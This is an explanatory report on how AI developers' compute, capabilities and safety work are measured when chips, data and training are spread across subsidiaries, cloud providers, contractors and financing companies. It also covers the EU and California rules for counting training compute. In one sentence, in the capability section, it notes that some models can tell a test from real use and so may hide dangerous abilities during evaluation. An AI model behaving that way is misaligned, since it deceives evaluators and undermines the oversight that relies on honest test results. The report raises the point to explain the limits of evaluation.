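# Measuring AI risk and compute when capabilities sit in subsidiaries and contractors

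## What is measured about an AI developer, and where does the developer end?

An AI developer is an organisation that makes AI models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large amounts of data how to write text, produce code or carry out tasks on a computer. The most capable models could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and future models might act outside anyone's control. Governments and researchers therefore closely watch the few developers that make the most capable models, measuring how much computing power each developer uses, what its models can do, and what it does to find and reduce risks.

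All of these measurements depend on what counts as the developer. A company may train a model on a second company's machines, with data that a third has prepared, and a fourth may sell the result. The company may also be a small part of a corporate group with quite different businesses. Anyone who publishes a figure for "the developer" has set a reporting boundary, on purpose or by accident, that determines which companies, activities or machines the figure includes.

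### Compute

"Compute" is short for computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word to cover specialised chips and the software and infrastructure they need.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers. A count of FLOP gives the total work that went into something: a model with a training compute of 10^26 FLOP took a hundred trillion trillion operations to make. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a measure of speed, the number of operations that a chip or a cluster of chips can perform each second; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) keeps the two carefully apart. A simple product connects them:

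training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × running time × share of top speed actually reached

A large fleet of chips running for weeks can use the same total compute as a smaller one running for months, and a reader cannot tell from the total who owned the chips.

Fleets mix chips of different makes, so comparing them requires a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, uses H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them come to about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures peak capacity, so it doesn't show how heavily the chips are used or on whose behalf.

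Developers use compute to make models and to run them. The first stage of making a model is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process enormous collections of text, images or sound for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and takes less compute but more human labour. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The same chips can do all of this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool, though its accounts show that serving customers took less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. The size of a developer's chip fleet is therefore a poor guide to how much compute went into any one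 model.

Governments value training compute largely because it can be estimated early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the request of the state's governor, notes that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and may do so anyway for its own budget, whereas test results aren't available until the model exists and effects on society can't be observed until people use it. An authority that knows of a planned run can ask for a risk assessment before the run starts, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends. A threshold such as the 10^26 operations in California's law exempts nearly everyone except the handful of companies that can afford runs of that size.

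Training compute serves as a proxy for capability and risk because, for about a decade, larger training runs were the main source of better models. That link has weakened. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how more of the recent gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Outsiders also struggle to check how much compute a developer used for training, since they may have to monitor the machines the developer uses, which may be in another company's building.

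In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI began publishing estimates of which companies own the leading AI chips because it believes the distribution of compute matters for the pace of AI progress and its effects on society.

### Capability

A model's capability is what it can do. Developers and outside testers try to measure it with evaluations, which are sets of tasks such as answering graduate-level science questions or finding weaknesses in software. Capability is much closer than compute to what governments worry about. The largest developers also base their own safety rules on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set capability levels at which the company must tighten its security and its controls on release (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). The California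 experts likewise recommend that a law against the misuse of a particular dangerous ability should classify models by their results on tests of that ability.

Tests cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of, which is the main reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* prefers compute as the threshold. Test results before release also do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be afterwards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Some models can tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden during testing.

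Capability also has a boundary problem. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, filters and other software. Such additions can make a model more capable or safer, and the company that adds them may not be the one that trained the model. An accurate evaluation of the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to a product that another firm builds on it.

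### Safety functions

Two developers with equally capable models can pose very different risks if only one of them watches for misuse. Safety functions are the work meant to find or reduce risks, including evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points), monitoring how people use the model, and reporting incidents. Evaluation is a safety function, but its results belong under capability.

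Governments want to know about this work so they can tell whether a developer has noticed its risks and addressed them. The reports that the California Department of Technology lists under the state's law include reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Researchers have mostly had to rely on what companies choose to publish. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 large developers on their openness. Their average scores were 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures they take against those risks.

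Safety work has no unit like the FLOP. Counts of staff, spending or completed tests measure effort, and a large team may still find little. It also matters who does the work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes evaluations by the developer, by contractors and by independent outsiders. It recommends that developers disclose whether they pay outside evaluators and whether they limit what those evaluators may publish.

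### The companies around a developer

Company law has settled terms for the ties between companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rule *Definitions of terms* (2011) defines control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means. A parent is a company that controls another, called its subsidiary. A related rule, reprinted in FindLaw's *Definitions of terms used in the rules and regulations*, describes a subsidiary as "a person controlled by another person", where "person" includes companies. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, so sister companies are affiliates even if they never do business together.

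Joint ventures, which are businesses that two or more companies own together, fit this scheme less neatly because sometimes no single owner controls them. Data centres are a common example. Epoch AI notes that some data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have outside co-owners, and that Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will too.

Many of the other firms that work with a developer have only a contract with it. A cloud provider rents out computing power. A contractor does part of the developer's work, such as preparing training data or testing models. A reseller sells access to a model that another company made. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud business sells Claude to its customers through its Bedrock platform.

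Six invented companies illustrate these relations. Parent owns Lab, which trains AI models, and Sister, a cloud company that rents machines to Lab and to many other customers. Lab also rents machines from Cloud, a provider unrelated to these three companies. Contractor makes training data for Lab, and Reseller sells access to Lab's model. Neither shares an owner with Lab.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

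A boundary by legal entity covers a single registered company. Drawn around Lab, it includes Lab's own staff, machines and tests, and leaves out Parent, Sister and every outside firm. It is the easiest boundary to enforce because a regulator can address one company, which keeps its own records and has officers who can sign for them. But a group can structure itself to keep resources outside the boundary. If Parent puts new machines into Sister, Lab's figure for the machines it owns stays the same, even though Lab can use all of them.

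A boundary based on control includes Parent and the companies it controls, Lab and Sister. It leaves out Cloud, Contractor and Reseller, however much they contribute. Moving machines from Lab to Sister no longer changes the total, but the total now includes machines unrelated to Lab's models, such as those Sister rents to a bank.

A project boundary includes all the work of making one model, whoever does it, and leaves out the rest of each company's business. This suits training compute, which is a property of a model and not of a company. For example, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) built its model Grok 4.5 with Cursor, a maker of coding tools, and the two released it before SpaceX finished buying Cursor, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Separate figures for each company's machines and staff would not have described that model. A project boundary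 can be hard to apply, though, because the records may be split among several companies.

Applied to the invented group, with machines counted where their owner is, the boundaries give these results:

| Activity or machines | Legal entity (Lab) | Control (Parent's group) | Project (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own machines and staff | In | In | Only what goes into the model |
| Sister's machines while they train the model | Out | In | In |
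| Sister's machines while other customers use them | Out | In | Out |
| Cloud's machines while they train the model | Out | Out | In |
| Contractor's data work for the model | Out | Out | In |
| Reseller's sales of access to the model | Out | Out | Out |

The entries for rented machines would change if the measurement followed use instead of ownership. Lab could then count the machines it rents from Cloud as its own compute, and adding Lab's figure to a figure for everything Cloud owns would count the same chips twice. Reseller falls outside all three boundaries, because even the project boundary ends once the model is finished. Measuring how many people use the model, and for what, requires extending the project boundary to cover the model's sale and operation.

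Greenhouse gas accountants have faced a similar choice for decades. GHG Protocol writes the most widely used standards for company emissions. Its current rules, described in the progress update *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), let a company count emissions in proportion to its ownership share, or count all emissions from operations it controls, either financially or day to day. Emissions elsewhere in its chain of suppliers and customers go into a separate account. The draft revision would abolish the ownership-share method, which only 2% of companies reporting emissions to the disclosure platform CDP chose in 2023. The final wording may still change, because GHG Protocol (2026) announced in July 2026 that it would merge its corporate standard with the International Organization for Standardization's. The separate account is the useful precedent for AI because it lets a company report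 work outside its control without adding it to its own total.

Real AI developers differ in much the same way as the invented companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). Each is roughly a Lab without a Sister. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parents that own enormous amounts of hardware, but they share it with their parents' other businesses. xAI was once the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute. It then merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI five months later, in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Musk has since announced another name, SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump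 directive*). SpaceX also rents machines to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its AI division. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, according to its share prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun to lease data-centre capacity from other partners, who will find the sites and power and manage the buildings.

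## How much compute does a developer have if it rents most of its machines?

A developer that rents its machines may have no compute or more than most of its rivals, depending on whether we count the machines it owns or the machines it uses. In the invented group, suppose Sister owns 1,000,000 H100e of capacity and Cloud owns 300,000. Lab owns none but uses 400,000 of Sister's and 200,000 of Cloud's.

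| Owner | Available to Lab (H100e) | Available to everyone else (H100e) | Total owned (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cloud | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Lab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All owners | 600,000 | 700,000 | 1,300,000 |

Lab's compute is 0 by ownership and 600,000 H100e by use. Both figures are correct, and the machines total 1.3 million H100e whether one sums them by owner or by user. Mixing the two methods counts some machines twice. Adding Lab's 600,000 to the fleets of Sister and Cloud gives 1.9 million, because those fleets already include every machine Lab uses.

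A figure for Parent's whole group doesn't measure Lab's compute either. It includes all 1,000,000 H100e that the group owns, although 600,000 of those serve other customers, and it excludes the 200,000 that Lab rents from Cloud.

### Estimating who owns the chips

Epoch AI has separate datasets on chip owners (April 2026) and chip users (September 2026). For the owners dataset, it estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from the makers' revenue and reported prices, and then divides those sales among buyers.

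Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, doesn't publish a list of its customers, but it tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each buyer spends on equipment and buildings, and sometimes revises it. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing investment, which seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

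Other chips are easier to attribute. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to a single category for Chinese buyers. For xAI, it estimates compute from the capacity of the company's data centres instead of from chip sales.

Epoch AI then converts the chips to H100e by their peak 8-bit speeds, so one Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

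On this count, Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The five American "hyperscalers" (companies with the largest data-centre fleets), which are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Cumulative chip sales exceed the number of chips in use, because a maker books its revenue on delivery to the first customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may then wait weeks or months for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

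### Estimating who uses them

The data on chip users cover the machines available to a developer for research, training and inference, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does not estimate how busy the machines are, so a rented chip that sits idle still counts. The figures also do not show how many operations went into any one model, which is a separate count with its own rules.

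Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from other disclosures. OpenAI is the only leading lab to have published its capacity over several years, which it gives in units of electrical power. It ended 2023 with 0.2 gigawatts (GW), 2024 with 0.6 and 2025 with 1.9. To convert power to H100e, Epoch AI assumes that the machines OpenAI added each year resembled the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. The mix matters because newer chips do more with the same electricity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including the rest of its server and the networking, so a megawatt runs roughly 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt provides about 1,210 H100e. As a result, OpenAI's estimated compute grew seventeenfold in two years, from 103,000 H100e to 1.74 million, while its power grew about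 ninefold.

A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

These are the estimates for December 2025 that Epoch AI published in September:

| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
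|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres |

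Epoch AI (2026) produces the intervals by running each model many times with different plausible inputs and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% of results. The intervals are only as reliable as Epoch AI's judgement of what is plausible, some of which it says is guesswork. The documentation also gives a somewhat higher result for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e (interval 587,000 to 787,000), from a model that includes a one-in-three chance that part of a new group of machines had started up by the end of the year.

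Anthropic's figure is based on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, described in Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, which said that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 GW. OpenAI was arguing that it had the larger fleet, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, whereas 1.4 GW would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips or many new machines added late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch AI widened the interval for Anthropic accordingly, and checked the result against the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, which alone held about 470,000 H100e.

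The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, a little under two-fifths of the machines running worldwide if installation takes three months. Nearly all of these machines also appear in the owners data under Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others, so adding the two datasets would count millions of chips twice, the same error as in the invented example.

### Labs inside larger companies

The interval for Google DeepMind is much wider than the one for OpenAI, even though DeepMind's parent owns most of the compute it uses and makes many of the chips. Outsiders can estimate Google's fleet fairly well, but they cannot see how Google divides it.

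Epoch AI begins with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 and estimates that about 69% of it, or 3.42 million, was running. Google has said that around half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Some of that half still runs DeepMind's Gemini models, for businesses that pay for them, and the rest goes to outside customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

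DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

DeepMind's compute = 0.46 × 3.42 million ≈ 1.58 million H100e

DeepMind's overall share of Google's computing capacity could plausibly be from 32% to 67%. If Google's fleet is held fixed, that range alone would give DeepMind between about 1.1 million and 2.3 million H100e, which accounts for most of the width of the published interval. Better data on chip sales would hardly narrow that interval. Google would have to disclose how it allocates its machines, and even then it would have to decide which projects count as DeepMind's, because work on the most advanced models overlaps with advertising and search.

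A similar problem arises with Meta, which uses large numbers of chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI assumes that the AI lab got between a third and four-fifths of the running machines, and calls this estimate "pretty rough". It then adds about 91,000 H100e that Meta may have rented from cloud providers, though that figure could be zero.

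SpaceXAI also belongs to a parent company, but its interval is the narrowest of the five. At the end of 2025, its two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, served little besides the lab, and the company had published their chip counts. A lab's compute is hard to measure because of its parent only when the parent has other uses for the same machines.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and it is debatable whether that compute should count as the labs'. Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for the machines and books all of the revenue. OpenAI did not pay for the machines on which Microsoft ran its models, so Epoch AI tries to leave those out. The table therefore treats similar machines differently for the two labs. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding them could change either lab's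 figure by 10–25%.

### Newer figures

The comparison across the five labs still stops at December 2025, and the November and early December 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* include no update. The fleets have grown a lot in the meantime, and the evidence for 2026 is mostly financial.

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's share prospectus lists commitments to suppliers, including about $114.5 billion to Google Cloud and $110 billion to Amazon, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026). But Tom's Hardware points out that the prospectus contains no figures in gigawatts and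 no breakdown by type of chip.

An analyst can estimate a developer's compute from its spending if the price is known. No power figure existed for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimated 209,000 H100e from a spending rate of about $3.6 billion a year and an assumed price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. The same calculation is much riskier now, because a billion dollars might buy three times as much compute under one contract as under another. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably equal to about 280,000 H100e, which works out at roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. For Meta's cloud contracts in 2025, Epoch AI assumed $1.20 to $1.50.

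The figures for SpaceX are better. By mid-2026 its two Memphis sites had about 1.4 million H100e, more than double the capacity at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI may not have been able to use all of it, because by then SpaceX was renting out computing capacity to others.

### When the owner rents to competitors

Until May 2026, Epoch AI could assume that everything in Colossus 1 and 2 served SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI. Then Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. None of the machines moved or changed owner, so SpaceX's total by ownership did not change. Measured by use, SpaceXAI's compute fell to about 1.1 million H100e, and Anthropic's rose by the amount SpaceXAI lost.

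Google's rental from SpaceX began in October. Without the capacity Google rents, SpaceXAI's mid-2026 fleet would be only about 800,000 H100e, though Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to around 1.8 million by early 2027. Reflection AI, a young developer, has a smaller contract. Google is now the world's largest owner of AI chips, and it also rents compute to Anthropic and from SpaceX. The right figure for Google therefore depends on whether the question is about the compute it owns, rents out or rents from others.

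Who uses a machine can also change much faster than who owns it. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that Anthropic's agreements with Musk's company were largely cancellable on 90 days' notice, while its leases of Broadcom equipment generally could not be cancelled. A yearly count of the machines each lab uses may miss a lab that doubles its capacity in spring and loses some of it by autumn. A count by owner would miss both changes, but it would identify the companies able to withdraw the machines, which is useful to a government that might want to stop a dangerous training run.

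Some cloud providers rent machines from other cloud providers. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets part of its capacity from CoreWeave and other "neoclouds", smaller providers that specialise in AI, and rents it to its own customers. CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and a single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of its revenue that year. If OpenAI trains a model on CoreWeave machines that it rents through Microsoft, then CoreWeave, Microsoft and OpenAI can each truthfully describe those machines as part of their capacity.

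Suppose that Sister rents the 100,000 H100e that Cloud still has free and rents them out to a bank. Sister then offers its customers 1.1 million H100e and Cloud offers 300,000. Adding these gives 1.4 million, which counts the 100,000 twice, even without including Lab. Attributing each chip to its owner, as Epoch AI does, avoids the double counting, but only if someone can tell which of the machines a cloud offers are its own, so anyone collecting reports from clouds would need that detail too.

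### Chips that belong to special-purpose companies

Chips are increasingly owned by companies that exist only to hold them, so ownership may not be the more reliable of the two measures, even though every chip has a legal owner.

When a technology company shares a data centre with outside investors, through a joint venture or a special-purpose company, Epoch AI counts the chips as the technology company's where it can. For example, it credits Colossus 2 to xAI, though investors own part of it. Epoch AI describes its ownership rule as informal and warns against using the figures to value anyone's assets. The rule is sensible for a reader who wants to know which companies control AI compute, because the investors want rent or a share of the profits and are unlikely to train a model.

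The rule works less well for the chips that Anthropic now leases. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI XPV Platform, a company that is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. It leases the chips to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

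Anthropic, Google and Broadcom did not want to own the chips. Anthropic had no credit rating and could not borrow enough, while Google and Broadcom preferred to keep the purchase off their balance sheets, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*.

The buildings for the same expansion belong to another set of owners, five project companies that have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct the data centres. They will rent the space to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will supply it to Anthropic. Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent. An inspector who traced such a cluster through property and equipment records would find a builder's subsidiary and a financing vehicle, and might not find Anthropic at all.

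Under a larger deal that followed in October, another purpose-built company will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries due to begin in 2027. Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) reports that two Anthropic subsidiaries signed the leases and the parent guaranteed the rent. Counting only the machines that the parent company itself owns or leases would therefore leave these out, because the parent is only the guarantor.

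It is unclear which company should count as the owner of these chips. Epoch AI has so far credited every TPU to Google, and says it will reconsider now that Broadcom is selling TPUs to outsiders. Crediting the financing company would match legal ownership but would fill the dataset with names most readers don't recognize. If ownership stands for control, Anthropic has the best claim, since it has exclusive use of the machines for five years. But by that standard, it is hard to justify crediting Amazon with chips it rents out on long, exclusive terms. Control could also pass to another company without the chips moving, because the financing contracts let Broadcom take over the lease of the XPV machines or arrange their sale if Anthropic defaults.

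Lab's parent could do the same. If Parent had Sister sell 400,000 H100e to a financing company and lease them back, the group would legally own 600,000 H100e instead of 1,000,000. Lab would still use the same 600,000 H100e as before. Use is harder to measure than ownership, but a sale of this kind doesn't change it.

### Chinese companies and offshore clouds

The gap between owning and using compute matters most politically for China, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. This figure leaves out two sources of compute, although people often treat such numbers as a measure of what Chinese developers have to work with.

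Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its charts leave these chips out unless the user switches on a separate category for them. Its central estimate for the Nvidia compute that Chinese buyers have acquired legally since 2022 is 400,000 H100 equivalents, so smugglers may well have brought in more than official dealers sold.

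Some Chinese companies also reportedly rent American chips in data centres abroad, which US export controls still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a customer of Oracle's AI cloud. The chips it uses there belong to Oracle, so Epoch AI's data on chip owners count them as American rather than Chinese. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent this way, and its data on chip users so far cover only the five American labs.

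## Which companies' work counts toward a model's training compute?

Several laws base duties on the compute used to train a model, regardless of how many machines its developer owns or rents. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the European duties in August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

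Much of the work behind a model may happen outside the company that releases it. Contractor may use a model to write training examples for Lab, and Sister may train a larger model for Lab's model to imitate. Depending on the counting rule, the training compute of Lab's model is about 6, 9 or 15.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only the largest figure exceeds California's threshold.

### Estimating the total

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two formulas. One starts from the machines, and multiplies the number of chips (N), their running time in seconds (L), the peak speed of one chip (H) and the share of that speed actually reached (U):

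C = N · L · H · U

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

The other formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model processes during training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the result, which gives the 6 in the formula.

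DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, suits a short calculation because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains the inputs. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion parameters for each one:

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware formula gives the same total if DeepSeek's chips ran at about 35% of their peak. They ran for 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds, and the Commission puts the peak speed of the closely related H100 at 989 trillion operations per second.

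The estimate depends heavily on which parameters P includes. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but doesn't use most of them for any given token. Counting them all would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times the figure for active parameters alone and far above the EU's threshold instead of below it. The Commission offers its formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models like DeepSeek's, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends counting only the active parameters.

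Both formulas are harder to apply to another company's work. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can use the hardware formula for machines it controls, but not for machines behind another company's paid service. The other formula requires the size of the model, which many companies keep secret. The two methods often disagree even for a developer's own work. Their estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in a sample of 23, so the study recommends reporting both. The Commission accepts any method as long as the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%.

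### Four sets of counting rules

The annex to the Commission's guidelines is the most detailed official rule. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The separate 10^23 test for whether a model is general-purpose counts only compute that directly changed the model's parameters.

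In May 2026 the European Commission's page for the guidelines still listed only the July 2025 version. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, but it describes the same 10^23 test and mentions no change to how compute is counted.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommended a fairly narrow count in its May 2024 *Issue Brief*, which is now mainly of historical interest. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that this approach would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. They instead offer lawmakers and standards bodies seven principles for counting everything a project spent, with a few exemptions.

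California's SB 53 deals with the matter in one sentence. The total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. (Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning is training by rewarding good answers.)

| Work | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | California's SB 53 |
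|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning the model itself | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | No rule | Counts | No rule |
| Public synthetic data | Exempt | No rule | Exempt if free and from others | No rule |
| Training a teacher model | Exempt | Out, as a separate model | Counts | No rule |
| Training a reward model | Exempt | Out, as a separate model | Counts | No rule |
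| Discarded branches | Exempt if only people learned from them | Exempt | Counts | No rule |
| Queries bought from another company's model | Counts if they produce private training data | No rule | Counts, by estimate | No rule |
| Open model used as a starting point | Counts | No clear rule | Exempt if from others | Counts |
| Safety testing | Exempt | No rule | Exempt | No rule |

Some of these entries depend on interpretation. The Forum's brief, for example, doesn't mention teacher or reward models, but it gives each separately trained model its own count, which excludes both. Casper and colleagues don't mention reward models either, but their principle of counting the whole project includes them.

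### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated over many runs, called forward passes. If the data is private, the Commission counts every forward pass, including those for material the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the forward passes for all 100.

This rule does not depend on who ran the model, so Contractor's data should count toward Lab's total just as Lab's own would. The annex has no example with an outside supplier, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a provider as a company that develops a model or has one developed, which fits this reading.

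Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate synthetic data for phi-4. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that this took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4, and described phi-4 as a relatively extreme case.

Erben and colleagues had advised against counting synthetic data that other models could reuse. They say a developer can reuse such data across training runs, like any other dataset, and they doubt that an auditor could tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. They also warn against rules that treat a company that makes such data differently from one that buys it. However, they acknowledge that the EU law's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed it.

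The Commission's rule is better at catching a developer that shifts compute from training to generating data. It also formally treats data Lab generates the same as data it buys from Contractor. In practice the two differ, because Lab has records of its own forward passes but may have none of Contractor's. The annex doesn't require Contractor to share those records, so Lab would have to ask for them in its contract.

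Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other web data. This is reasonable, but if Contractor posted its dataset online before Lab used it, Lab's total would exclude the compute used to produce the data, even though the model would be the same. The annex has no exception for data that a developer or its supplier has just published. It also doesn't explain how to treat data that is on sale to anyone but not free to download.

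None of the four rules counts the compute used to serve a finished model to its users. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to such use. Running the same model on the same machine can therefore count toward a training total if the output goes into Lab's data, but not if it goes to a customer.

### Teachers, reward models and discarded versions

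In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". This can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using about 3% of the compute. Meta used distillation to make the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

The Commission exempts the compute used to train the teacher, so Lab would not have to count it for Sister's teacher or for one Lab had trained itself. The exemption covers only the teacher's training. If the teacher then writes private examples for the student, the compute for those forward passes seems to count as synthetic data generation.

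Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too, because without it the student would have needed more compute to reach the same ability. But a teacher can have many students, and counting all of its compute toward each could make a weak student look like a very capable model. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's compute contributes to the student's ability. Leaving the teacher out, however, may keep both companies below a threshold. For example, Lab's model at 6 × 10^25 FLOP and Sister's teacher at 5 × 10^25 are each under 10^26.

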